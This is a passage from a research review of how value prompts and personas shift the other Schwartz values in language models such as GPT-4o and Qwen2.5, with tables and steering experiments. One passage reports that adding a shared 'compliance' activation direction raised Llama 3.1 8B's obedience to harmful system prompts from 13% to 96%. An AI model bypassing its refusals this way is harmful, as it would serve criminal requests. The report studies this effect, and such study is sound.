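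The direction of a shift seems more dependable than its size. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that varied the model's role, the value definitions and the answer scale, then asked whether a scenario encouraged or discouraged each value. The changes mostly affected the strength of the model's answers, and less often their direction. Benevolence was among the values that varied most with the wording, which makes a small fall in it hard to measure. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also found that wording moderately affected the values models reported about themselves, but had very little effect on their choices in decision tasks.

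Kim and colleagues also gave models instructions about several values at once, which is a more direct test of conflict between values. Similar values, such as benevolence and universalism, rose together roughly as instructed, but opposing values interfered with each other. When the prompt said to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, one often dropped sharply while the other fell less or rose slightly. In prompts about five values, the one with the strongest positive instruction dominated. If a prompt strongly favoured universalism, conformity could fall even when the same prompt asked for slightly more of it. These results suggest that some values are hard for models to combine. They don't clearly show that promoting one value suppresses its opposite, because the prompts mentioned all the values involved.

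### What a pooled circle leaves out

Rozen's and Yehudai's teams found their circles by pooling runs with different value prompts and correlating the scores. This method can miss how each prompt changed the scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model rates achievement and benevolence from 1 to 6. With an achievement prompt, it gives achievement 6 and benevolence 4. With a benevolence prompt, it gives achievement 4 and benevolence 6. Across the two runs, the values correlate at −1, a perfect opposition. Suppose also that the model gives both values the same score without a value prompt. The table shows how the prompts changed the ratings, depending on that score.

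| Unprompted score for both values | Change in the target value | Change in the opposing value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −2 |

The correlation is −1 in every row, but only the last two rows show any suppression. In the top row, the achievement prompt makes the model more benevolent than it was unprompted. These outcomes are very different for the company with the career-coaching assistant, but the correlation doesn't distinguish them because it is calculated without the unprompted score.

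The same thing can happen with a full circle. Suppose each of ten prompts raises its target value by two points and the two neighbouring values by one point, and leaves the other seven unchanged. Across the ten pooled runs, the correlation is 0.55 between neighbours, −0.14 between values two steps apart and −0.36 between values further apart, including opposites. On a map, the ten values form a circle in the right order, even though no prompt lowered any value. Benevolence correlates negatively with achievement only because achievement stays at its usual level in the runs that raise benevolence, which are the runs for benevolence and its neighbours.

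The order of the circle is still informative, because if each prompt raised only its target, every pair of values would correlate at −0.11 and the map would have no meaningful order. The pooled results are therefore good evidence that a value prompt also raises the values next to its target, as the theory predicts. They are much weaker evidence that it lowers the opposing value. Rozen's curve doesn't settle this either, since it shows that opposing values end up below neighbouring ones, but not whether they end up below their starting level.

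The links to behaviour have this limit too. Yehudai and colleagues gave the models the value and behaviour questionnaires separately, then combined the answers. The two sets of answers are linked by the prompt, so a correlation between benevolence and helping means that the benevolence persona scores high on both and some other personas score low. It doesn't show that the benevolence prompt made the model more helpful than usual.

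Each value prompt in effect creates a different imaginary person, so pooling the answers is like surveying ten people with strong and different priorities. The pooled answers form a circle that describes differences between people, as Schwartz's does. To learn how activating one value changes the others, researchers have to subtract the model's unprompted scores from its prompted ones, as several later studies have done. Both teams had already collected unprompted scores, but Rozen's team used them as a weak-prompt comparison, and Yehudai's team mixed them into the simulated population as the 53% of people with no dominant value.

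## What one value prompt does to the other nine values: measurements from 2025 onward

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared prompted scores with an unprompted baseline, which the pooled studies had not done. Using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, they tested one prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values and reported how each prompt affected all ten scores.

### What counts as a benevolent answer

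Han's team avoided standard questionnaires because models have probably seen them in training. Their test uses 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, an advice column and a Reddit forum, each with five answers written by GPT-4o. The researchers paid 681 people to rate how similar these answers were to their own thoughts and to fill in a short Portrait Values Questionnaire. An answer counts towards a value if people's agreement with it had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much they cared about that value. The model then rates the same answers on a six-point scale. Its score for a value is its average rating of the answers that count towards that value, minus its average rating of all the answers.

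This ties the scores to what people with a given value agree with, which can be surprising. For example, one answer advises a lonely person to get back in touch with family and old friends. The people who agreed with it tended to care more about achievement and power and less about benevolence, even though the advice sounds benevolent.

Some of these links must be due to chance. The 520 answers and ten values give 5,200 correlations. With about 46 raters per answer, around 220 of those would reach 0.3, positive or negative, by chance alone, and the team found 549. Some answers also count towards several values, usually close neighbours on the value circle, so neighbouring scores will rise together partly because they share answers.

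### Ten prompts and a hundred shifts

The system prompt, headed "Your Profile", told GPT-4o which value it held and defined that value in a phrase. The table shows how far each score moved from the unprompted baseline. Rows and columns follow the order of the circle, and the target value is in bold.

| Prompt | Pow. | Ach. | Hed. | Stim. | Self-dir. | Univ. | Ben. | Trad. | Conf. | Sec. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
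| Power | **+0.55** | +0.49 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.28 | −1.10 | −0.86 | −0.35 | +0.30 | +0.47 |
| Achievement | +0.18 | **+0.19** | −0.28 | +0.10 | +0.63 | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Hedonism | −0.09 | +0.17 | **+0.77** | +0.24 | +0.07 | −0.83 | −0.89 | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.06 |
| Stimulation | +0.02 | −0.06 | +0.67 | **+0.33** | +0.24 | −0.82 | −0.25 | +0.14 | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Self-direction | −0.14 | −0.12 | +0.27 | +0.10 | **+0.48** | +0.06 | −0.32 | −0.17 | −0.29 | +0.39 |
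| Universalism | −0.41 | −0.22 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +0.48 | **+0.66** | +0.05 | +0.33 | −0.03 | +0.59 |
| Benevolence | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.36 | +0.44 | +0.24 | **+0.11** | +0.21 | +0.41 | +1.08 |
| Tradition | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.39 | −0.49 | −0.12 | +0.16 | −0.75 | **+0.70** | +0.75 | +0.57 |
| Conformity | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.33 | −0.24 | +0.36 | +0.19 | −0.03 | +0.06 | **+0.38** | +0.45 |
| Security | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.67 | +0.84 | +0.22 | +0.00 | +0.17 | +0.54 | **+0.56** |

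Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's responses to value prompts fit Schwartz's circle of values. The power prompt raised achievement, which is next to power on the circle, and lowered universalism, which is opposite power, by more than a point. They list several other pairs that behaved as Schwartz's theory predicts, such as hedonism with tradition and security with stimulation.

The listed pairs fit the value circle, but others don't. Self-direction and security are opposites on the circle, yet each prompt raised the other value, and the security prompt raised self-direction more than it raised security. This may be because the test is about giving advice, and sensible advice often encourages both caution and self-reliance. The tradition prompt lowered benevolence, which is next to tradition on the circle, by 0.75.

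Every prompt raised its target value, but only four of the ten (power, hedonism, self-direction and universalism) raised it more than any other value. The benevolence prompt barely raised benevolence but raised security by over a point. Han's team take this to mean that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well. A separate trial suggests that the problem extends beyond benevolence. They asked GPT-4o to write 80 answers, each expressing a particular value, and only nine correlated with the intended value among people. The answers GPT-4o attributes to people who hold a value seem to differ from the answers such people give, which would make a value prompt miss its target on this test even if the model followed it faithfully.

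The achievement row is the most relevant one for the company with the career-coaching assistant. The achievement prompt barely lowered benevolence (by 0.07), but it lowered universalism by 0.67, over three times as much as it raised achievement. Bardi's team had seen something similar in people, whose universalism tended to fall more than their benevolence when they became more self-interested.

### Averages by value group

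Single cells in a table like this are noisy, and Han's team give no margins of error. Averaging the cells by value group makes the pattern easier to see. The averages below were calculated for this report from the article's figures. They leave out hedonism, which belongs to two groups.

| Prompts for | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
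| Self-transcendence | +0.27 | −0.29 | +0.11 | +0.43 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.68 | +0.35 | +0.07 | +0.16 |
| Openness to change | −0.33 | −0.08 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
| Conservation | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.46 |

Compared with the unprompted baseline, prompting for self-transcendence or self-enhancement clearly suppresses its opposite. Self-enhancement prompts lower self-transcendence by 0.68, while the reverse effect is less than half as large. Prompting for openness or conservation barely lowers its opposite. Counting hedonism as openness increases both of those drops to about 0.14, which is still small.

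Some orthogonal value groups moved more than opposite ones. Self-transcendence prompts raised conservation by 0.43, more than they raised self-transcendence itself, and openness prompts lowered self-transcendence by 0.33. In the 2009 self-confrontation experiment, by contrast, no orthogonal group changed significantly.

Centring the scores can't explain much of this, since a half-point rise in the target value would lower each of the other nine by only about 0.05.

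### Almost any profile makes GPT-4o less benevolent

The columns of the large table show a pattern that has little to do with the circle. Security and self-direction each rose under eight of the ten prompts. Benevolence fell under seven, stayed level under one and rose slightly under two.

A second set of prompts in the same article helps to explain this. Han's team gave 25 demographic personas to GPT-4o, in the same "Your Profile" format, to see whether it would stereotype people. Each persona contained one fact, such as being male, Hindu, aged 20 to 39 or politically left-wing. None included a value, yet all 25 raised security and lowered benevolence, the latter by between 0.10 and 0.73.

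The next table compares the shifts under the two kinds of prompt. The unprompted scores are averages across three versions of GPT-4o. For value prompts, each shift is the average over the nine prompts that targeted some other value.

| Value | Unprompted score | Shift, other value prompts | Shift, 25 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −0.27 | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Achievement | −0.30 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
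| Hedonism | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Stimulation | +0.06 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Self-direction | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| Universalism | +0.37 | −0.28 | −0.34 |
| Benevolence | +0.66 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| Tradition | −0.43 | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Conformity | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Security | +0.25 | +0.39 | +0.33 |

The last two columns correlate at about 0.83. They differ mainly on self-direction, which most value prompts raised but personas sometimes raised and sometimes lowered. Otherwise, telling GPT-4o that it values something has much the same side effects as giving it a persona, such as a person with a master's degree.

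One explanation is that any profile takes GPT-4o out of its default character. Its training rewarded it for acting as a considerate assistant, and almost any person it might play instead will be less concerned with others' welfare. This fits the falls in benevolence and universalism. It would also explain why the benevolence prompt had little effect, since that prompt replaced an assistant that already scored high on benevolence with a person who also did.

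Another possibility is that benevolence fell because it started so high. If a profile makes the model's answers less consistent, high scores should fall towards the average and low scores should rise. This may partly explain the drops in benevolence and universalism. But security and self-direction also started above average and rose, while achievement and power started low and hardly moved.

Leaving the assistant character is therefore the better of the two explanations, though it doesn't account for the rise in security. GPT-4o may represent ordinary people as cautious and conventional. Conformity rose under 24 of the 25 personas, including the left-wing one (by 0.41). In the European Social Survey, which Han's team used for comparison, left-wing people score slightly below average on conformity.

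A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. The prompt could describe an AI assistant that values achievement, which would give the model a value profile without making it play a different character. If benevolence still fell, leaving the assistant character couldn't be the cause.

### Personas as a control group

In the 2009 experiments, the control group also did a priming task, with words about furniture, clothing or food. GPT-4o's unprompted baseline is more like a control group that did no task. A closer match to the 2009 control would be a prompt with an irrelevant profile, such as one that gives the model brown hair. Nobody ran that condition, but the 25 personas can stand in for it. The next table repeats the averages by value group with the average persona shift subtracted.

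| Prompts for | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.66 | −0.34 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.28 | +0.30 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Openness to change | +0.06 | −0.13 | +0.25 | −0.32 |
| Conservation | +0.36 | −0.11 | −0.09 | +0.21 |

This pattern looks much more like the circle. More than half of the large fall in self-transcendence under self-enhancement prompts disappears, because an average persona also lowers self-transcendence by 0.39. Openness prompts now clearly lower conservation, which the general rise in security and conformity had hidden. Most of the orthogonal shifts also shrink, although conservation prompts now appear to raise self-transcendence more than they raise conservation.

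The personas aren't a neutral control, because several of them, such as the Muslim and right-wing ones, could themselves be expected to raise tradition or conformity. Still, the result suggests that a value prompt has two effects on GPT-4o. The model stops answering as the assistant, which has roughly the same effect whatever the prompt contains, and it moves towards the target value and away from opposing ones. Abootorabi and colleagues make a comparable correction when they test activation steering, by subtracting each value's average shift before they look for the circle.

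The table with personas subtracted is the better test of Schwartz's theory. A company cares about the unadjusted table, since its users will get the whole shift, including the part that any profile would have caused. The change in benevolence under the achievement prompt has opposite signs in the two tables. Benevolence fell by 0.07 from the baseline but was still 0.38 higher than under an average persona.

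### The four predictions

The large table also lets us check the cosine formula. With ten equally spaced values, each is between zero and five steps from the target. Averaging the shifts at each distance, as Rozen's team did with raw scores, cancels the shared shift. Because the shifts are measured from a baseline, they also show whether scores fell for values on the far side of the circle.

| Steps from target | Average shift in GPT-4o | Cosine formula |
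|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| 1 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.47 |

The shifts decline with distance almost all the way around the value circle, and this pattern is the fair test of the theory. They are also smaller than the formula predicts at every distance beyond zero, especially at the largest distances.

As predicted, the target value rose under all ten prompts, by between 0.11 and 0.77. Neighbouring values were also predicted to rise, and 17 of 20 did. Some of the neighbours' rise comes from answers that count towards two neighbouring values at once.

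The evidence that prompting for one value suppresses its opposite is mixed. The opposing value fell under all but two of the ten prompts, those for self-direction and security, which raised each other. The average fall was 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.16, which on its own is weak evidence of a fall. The values four steps away on the circle fell slightly more, and their average includes twice as many values. Taken together, the values on the far side of the circle do fall, by roughly half as much as the target value rises.

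The prediction about orthogonal values holds only on average. Values two or three steps from the target moved by an average of 0.02 because large rises and falls mostly cancelled out. A typical one moved by 0.25, about half as much as the target. The largest rise in the table was in security under the benevolence prompt, three steps from the target, so someone who used the circle to decide which side effects to check for would have missed it.

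So the circle describes the average effect of ten prompts quite well, but it describes the effect of any one prompt rather badly. These results come from one model and one wording of each prompt, so it is hard to know how many of the exceptions would remain if the wording changed.

### Predicting side effects with a causal graph

A map drawn from the model's own behaviour might predict the effect of a single prompt better than the circle does. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such maps for two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. The maps are causal graphs, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second.

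The 17 values came from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires, and each had to have more than 20 questions. Only achievement is also one of Schwartz's ten values. The others include empathy, resilience, social cynicism and anxiety disorder, which isn't a value in any ordinary sense.

The study measured how the values varied together by having each model answer as 100 invented people, each with a name, gender, job and personality type. It then repeated this while changing features inside the model. Including the runs that used no role, this gave 2,525 sets of scores. An algorithm started with a link between every pair of values, deleted the links between values that were unrelated once others were held constant, and worked out a direction for the remaining links.

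They tested the graphs on 25 new roles and new questions. When a role changed one value, they checked how often the values downstream of it also changed. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to draw a graph for the same 17 values, guided by Schwartz's theory and common sense. The table shows how often values changed when each graph had predicted a change and when it had not.

| Model and graph | Predicted to change | Not predicted to change |
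|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, graph learned from the model | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, graph based on Schwartz | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B, graph learned from the model | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B, graph based on Schwartz | 45% | 50% |

The learned graphs were modestly useful. The graphs based on Schwartz were misleading, because the values they marked as safe changed more often than the values they marked as at risk. Kang and colleagues conclude that the structure of values inside language models differs from the human one even after alignment training.

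The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. Schwartz's theory doesn't specifically cover most of the 17 values, so the test in effect compares the learned graphs with GPT-4o's guesses. The theory also describes which values are compatible, not which values cause others. The learned graphs had an advantage too, because they came from the same models they were used to predict.

More basically, the measure can't show whether one value suppresses another, because it counts a value as changed if its score differs at all from the score without a role, in either direction. A graph could therefore predict perfectly which values would change without showing whether achievement makes a model more or less benevolent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem in newer models, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, by measuring how steeply each behaviour rises or falls as the steering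 gets stronger, but it doesn't test prompts.

Kang's most useful finding for prompting may be that a role changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma-2B and 7.7 in Llama-3-8B, while changing a single internal feature shifted only about four in either model. The roles described a job and a personality type. Like GPT-4o's demographic personas, they show that a prompt can shift many values without naming any, though Kang's figures don't indicate whether the shifts went in the same direction each time.

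### How much carries over to newer models

These studies used old models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, which date from 2024 and were small even then. Small models may not have firm priorities for a value prompt to change. In Han's test, Llama 3.1 8B gave all ten of Schwartz's values nearly the same score, while the 405B version scored benevolence 1.39 points higher than tradition.

Nobody appears to have repeated Han's ten-by-ten table or Kang's graphs on a leading model from 2026. Judging by Han's figures, a repeat could give quite different results. The unprompted benevolence score went from −0.22 to +0.92 between two versions of Mistral Small released about four months apart, a larger change than any of the 35 prompts produced in GPT-4o's benevolence score.

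The closest evidence from newer models contradicts the results from the GPT-4o personas. *Do LLMs Have Values?* tests 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by giving them personas under varying economic and social pressure. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while benevolence and universalism hardly changed. Kim's team similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4's benevolence stayed close to its default when a prompt told the model to reject that value.

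Benevolence may simply be harder to shift in newer models. But the 106-model study measured shifts from a neutral baseline, and if that baseline already included a persona, the results would not show any change caused by leaving the assistant character. The two tests also disagree about GPT-4o even without pressure. Han and colleagues find that benevolence is its top value and achievement is near the bottom, while *Do LLMs Have Values?* lists stimulation, universalism and achievement as its top three. Such different starting points make it hard to compare how far a model moved.

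In the studies by Han's team and Kang's team and in the 106-model study, models rated statements or chose between set answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied written advice in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. Their prompts named two values that mattered to a particular user and to the question, and could also name up to two that the user cared little about. Most of the work used Llama 3.1 8B. Scores from an automatic judge showed that the advice was hardest to match to users who prioritized self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's helpful, cautious defaults work against those values.

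Fifty-one people also rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how strongly pieces of advice expressed various values. They were not told to weigh one value against another.

| Values rated | No value prompt | Value prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two target values | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 |
| Other values relevant to the question | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

Readers noticed a little more of the target values and no less of anything else. This is the most reassuring result so far for a company worried about side effects, and the readers saw the kind of text a customer would see. But the middle row mixes neighbours of the target with opposing values, so a rise in one could have cancelled a fall in the other. A study of this size would also probably miss a fall of about 0.1 of a point, which is all we would expect if opposing values fell by about half as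 much as the target rose, as in GPT-4o.

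## Why a prompted model might show the human pattern: evidence from inside the model, 2025 to 2026

When a prompt assigned GPT-4o a value, its scores moved in roughly the order of the value circle. The reason could be the same as in people, if achievement and benevolence compete inside the model so that pursuing one leaves less room for the other. But a model could also produce the pattern without any competition. Its training text describes many ambitious people, and if it tends to portray them as keen on status and not very generous, a model told to be ambitious could adopt those traits too. The model could also draw on Schwartz's theory, since his papers and questionnaires are easy to find online. Or it could just comply with the prompt, which would explain why the assigned value rises but not why any other value moves.

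| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Competing motives | The opposing value falls mainly when the model can't serve both values, and much less when one answer can serve both |
| Learned associations | Side effects follow the way people describe each other, even where this departs from the circle |
| Recall of the theory | The circle is clearest on published questionnaires and fades on unfamiliar material |
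| Compliance | Part of the prompt's effect inside the model is the same whatever value it names |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Competing motives and learned associations are especially hard to tell apart because people with competing motives wrote the text that models are trained on. If ambitious people help less because they are busy getting ahead, text about them will reflect that, and a model trained on it can show the same pattern without having competing motives.

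One detail of the GPT-4o results favours associations over competing motives as the explanation. The model rated each piece of advice separately, so it could have agreed strongly with both ambitious and public-spirited answers. The achievement prompt still lowered its universalism score, by about twice as much as an average persona did. Competing motives can explain this only if they work like the frame of mind that Maio and colleagues proposed, which reduces concern for others even when helping requires no sacrifice.

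### Do models recognise the questionnaire?

Two later studies by Jongwook Han, who led the *Value Portrait* study of GPT-4o, and his colleagues bear on these explanations. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 models knew four psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. When the key word of an item was blanked out, the models supplied it 57% of the time on average. Given an item and the list of ten values, they usually named the value it measures (an F1 score of 0.91). Asked to choose the answer that would produce a particular score, they missed by an average of 0.35 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.17 for random choices.

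The last two tasks don't require any memory of the questionnaire, since wanting to be rich obviously has to do with power. Missing words can also be guessed from the rest of the sentence, and even models near the bottom of the ranking got about 41% of them. When models were given only an item's number and asked for its text, their attempts were slightly less similar in meaning to the real items than Schwartz's definitions of the values were (0.37 against 0.41). The study is therefore good evidence that models understand the questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that they have memorised it. It also didn't test whether they knew the order of the values around the circle, which they would need to know to lower the right untargeted values.

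Recall also does not easily explain the GPT-4o results. That test's scoring key came from people's reactions to the test's answers, so GPT-4o could not have recalled it. A model following Schwartz's theory would not have raised self-direction more than security when prompted for security. Yehudai and colleagues used a published questionnaire and put Schwartz's definitions in the prompts, so recall may still have made the circles they found neater.

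### A direction for each value, with and without a prompt

The other study looked inside the models. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in them that corresponds to a concept. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked for two such directions per value. They took 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and had models answer them both with and without a value prompt. GPT-4o-mini then sorted each set of answers by whether they expressed the value, and the team calculated:

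value direction = average activation in answers that express the value − average activation in answers that don't

The researchers derived what they call the intrinsic direction from unprompted answers, and the prompted direction from answers to value prompts. The prompts used five templates with many variations. One began "Let's roleplay", and another used the "Your Profile" format from the GPT-4o study.

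The intrinsic and prompted directions for the same value overlapped. To find out what each contributed, the researchers added them to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, while it answered questions about its values. They then repeated the test after subtracting from each direction the part it shared with the other. The table shows the average rise in the target value across ten values and five languages.

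| Direction added | Questionnaire, 1 to 6 | Free text, scored 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect without the overlap, while the intrinsic direction kept 27%. In free text, each kept about half. So what a prompt adds to the model's usual way of expressing a value matters most when the model picks from fixed answers. This is a reason for caution about the many circles that researchers have found with questionnaires. The questionnaire figures also somewhat overstate the effects of both directions, because the team used the same questionnaire to choose where in the model to add them.

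The ten shared directions fit Schwartz's circle only weakly, although Han, Lim and colleagues cite that fit as evidence that the shared part carries the meaning of the values. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the ten values scored 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.23 for random directions and 0.17 with shuffled labels. In the other two models, the shared directions beat random ones by less than 0.01. The four value groups scored higher, at 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions scored 0.53 to 0.56 because four points are easy to fit.

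Tests in a set of text-adventure games that count power-seeking and unethical acts give better evidence that the directions are meaningful. Adding the prompted power direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking by 11.3%, and adding the intrinsic one raised it by 6.6%. Both benevolence directions lowered it by about 3%. The comparison was with the same model without steering, so adding a benevolence direction did reduce behaviour tied to an opposing value. But the reduction is small and comes from one model, and steering is a different intervention from prompting.

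### What a prompt adds whatever the value

Subtracting each intrinsic direction from its prompted counterpart left ten similar remainders, with an average cosine of 0.476 between pairs. They should have had little in common if a prompt only strengthened the value it names. The similarity is expected if the model was complying with the prompts, but the method also makes it likely. Every answer in the prompted set came with a value prompt, so the answers that expressed the value were also the ones that followed the prompt. Comparing them with the rest was bound to pick up some of the difference between following a prompt and ignoring it.

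The researchers next tried the average remainder on tasks unrelated to Schwartz's values. It made models much more likely to obey harmful system prompts. On one set of harmful requests, the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered under at least one of nine system prompts rose from 13% to 96%. The remainder helped slightly with a translation task in which the model had to give a person's job title the requested grammatical gender. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 46% to 52%. But on simple instructions, such as including a keyword or using a certain format, Llama's accuracy fell from 30% to 15%.

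Han, Lim and colleagues interpret the common direction as a general mechanism for complying with instructions, which can't add skills that a model lacks. The direction may have more to do with taking on a role. The harmful system prompts told the model to become a character, such as a coder for a crime syndicate, and value prompts also ask it to become a certain kind of person. Steering Llama with the direction halved its score on simple instructions, which shouldn't happen if the direction is for following instructions in general, although pushing a model hard in any direction can make its output worse.

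Either reading helps explain why almost any profile shifted GPT-4o's values similarly, since any profile would activate the common direction. To test this, researchers could add the common direction alone and measure benevolence.

The common part may also hide some of the opposition between values. Han, Lim and colleagues compared their directions with existing ones for forgiveness and altruism. The intrinsic power direction pointed away from forgiveness (a cosine of −0.21), while the prompted one pointed slightly towards it (0.09). The cosine with altruism was also higher for the prompted power direction (0.23) than for the intrinsic one (0.03). The forgiveness and altruism directions also came from persona prompts, so all the prompted directions probably contain some of the same role-taking. This may also be why subtracting the average persona from GPT-4o's shifts revealed the circle of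 values.

### Looking for the circle before instruction tuning

Compliance can't explain why untargeted values would move in the order of the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues provide better evidence on this because they also studied base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions.

Each of their 26,428 examples consists of a question, an answer that expresses a value, and an answer that is neutral about it. Questionnaires supplied only 3.4% of the examples. The rest came from real arguments about politics, religion and other public matters, which crowdworkers had labelled with the values behind them. The labels split Schwartz's ten values into 20 narrower ones.

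The researchers used 200 examples per value to find a steering direction for each. They subtracted the average of all 20 directions, then calculated the cosine between every pair, which gave a matrix with 190 distinct pairs. With 20 equally spaced values, the circle predicts:

expected cosine = cos(18° × number of steps between the two values)

Neighbours should therefore have a cosine of 0.95 and opposites −1. The table shows how well the order of the actual cosines in Qwen3.5-9B matched the predicted order, for the model's ordinary activations and five steering methods. The last column shows how much each method increased the base model's rate of choosing the answer expressing the target value.

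| Source of the directions | Correlation, base model | Correlation, instruction-tuned | Gain in target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations, no steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |
| Average difference between answers (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 points |
| The same, using separated features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 points |
| Trained on the model's output (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 points |
| Trained on preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 points |
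| Estimated from one training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 points |

With a correlation of 0.51, the circle is recognisable but accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the cosines. The published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, overstates the certainty because it was calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, when they all come from the same 20 directions.

The circle remained when the team paraphrased every question and answer, so it doesn't depend on particular wording. A more serious problem is that one argument can have several labels. An argument for free hospitals might be labelled both benevolence and universalism, which would make the directions for those two values more alike. When the researchers favoured examples with a single label, the highest base-model correlation in the table fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for ordinary activations also fell, so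 the change of examples may explain part of the drop. However, about half of the new examples still had several labels.

*Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), a paper about detecting values in text, suggests a way to test whether the steering directions follow Schwartz's theory or just reflect which values people tend to argue for together. It builds one set of distances between values from Schwartz's order and another from how often two value labels occur together. The steering directions could be compared with both sets.

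Even so, these results favour learned associations over the alternatives. The circle was clearer before instruction tuning than after it, and the opposite would be expected if compliance produced it. Recall is also unlikely to be the source, because the examples were mostly ordinary arguments, not questionnaire items. Larger models had clearer circles. With the simplest method, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B version. This makes sense if larger models learn more of the associations in their training text.

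The last three methods in the table adjust a direction according to its effect on the model's output, without comparing how the model represents the two kinds of answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, two of them raised the target value almost as much as the other methods, but their directions had no clear circle. A value can therefore rise in a model's answers without neighbouring values changing in the order the circle predicts. The contrast is less clear in Llama 3.1 8B, because these methods raised the target by only 6 to 8 points, compared with about 18 to 20 for most of the others.

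### Do opposing values fall when researchers steer a model?

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered the models towards each value in turn and measured the effect on the other 19. With the methods that showed a clear circle, the effect generally declined with distance from the target. They conclude that steering towards a value strengthens compatible values and suppresses opposing ones.

But their main measures don't establish suppression, because the researchers first subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average change in each measured value. Suppose steering towards achievement raises power by 12 points, stimulation by 8 and benevolence by 4. Subtracting the average of 8 leaves +4, 0 and −4, so benevolence seems to fall even though it rose.

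None of this rules out competing motives. A direct test would give a model an achievement prompt and two versions of a request for help, one where helping a colleague would make the model's character lose a promotion and one where helping would have no downside. If motives compete, the model should become less helpful mainly in the first version. If the model is inferring the rest of an ambitious person's character from the prompt, it should become less helpful in both.

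### How a prompt differs from a prime

The human experiments that found suppression mostly used primes, and a value prompt differs from a prime in almost every respect that matters.

| | Prime in the 2009 experiments | Value prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How the value comes up | Incidentally, in a sentence puzzle or memory task | Explicitly, as something the model or its persona cares about |
| Whether its purpose is noticeable | Participants see the words but shouldn't connect them with the next task | The prompt openly concerns the answers that follow |
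| How long it lasts | The task usually ends before the measurement | The prompt stays in the input while the model writes every word |
| Whose value it is | One that the participant may already hold | One that the prompt assigns |

Putting a word puzzle full of achievement words early in a conversation, then making an unrelated request for help, would be closer to priming than a value prompt is. Kovač's team put random paragraphs before a questionnaire, which also resembles priming more than a value prompt does, although the paragraphs weren't designed to activate a particular value.

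Value self-confrontation is a better match for a value prompt in some ways, because people know that it concerns values. But it aims to change people's own priorities, whereas a value prompt has an effect only while it is in place. The closer human counterpart is an actor, or a volunteer asked to fill in a questionnaire as an ambitious person would.

The wording of the prompts supports this comparison, since many of them explicitly ask the model to imagine being someone or to play a role. The way prompted models write also supports it. Han, Lim and colleagues found that the prompted directions favoured a narrow set of obvious words, such as "success" for achievement, while the intrinsic directions favoured a wider range. Prompts that described ambitious behaviour without naming the value narrowed the vocabulary almost as much. A model given a value prompt seems to overplay the part, as an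 inexperienced actor might.

The comparison fits less well when a company tells its assistant to value achievement without giving it a new character. This is more like briefing an employee, who may follow the instruction without pretending to be someone else. Even then, the employee knows what the employer wants, while participants in a priming experiment are not supposed to know what the experimenter is after.

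If acting is the right comparison, the failed replications of priming are weak evidence about whether value prompts work, because people can clearly answer as someone else when asked. But the failures do mean that the 2009 priming experiments can't be cited as support for a fall in a prompted model's benevolence.

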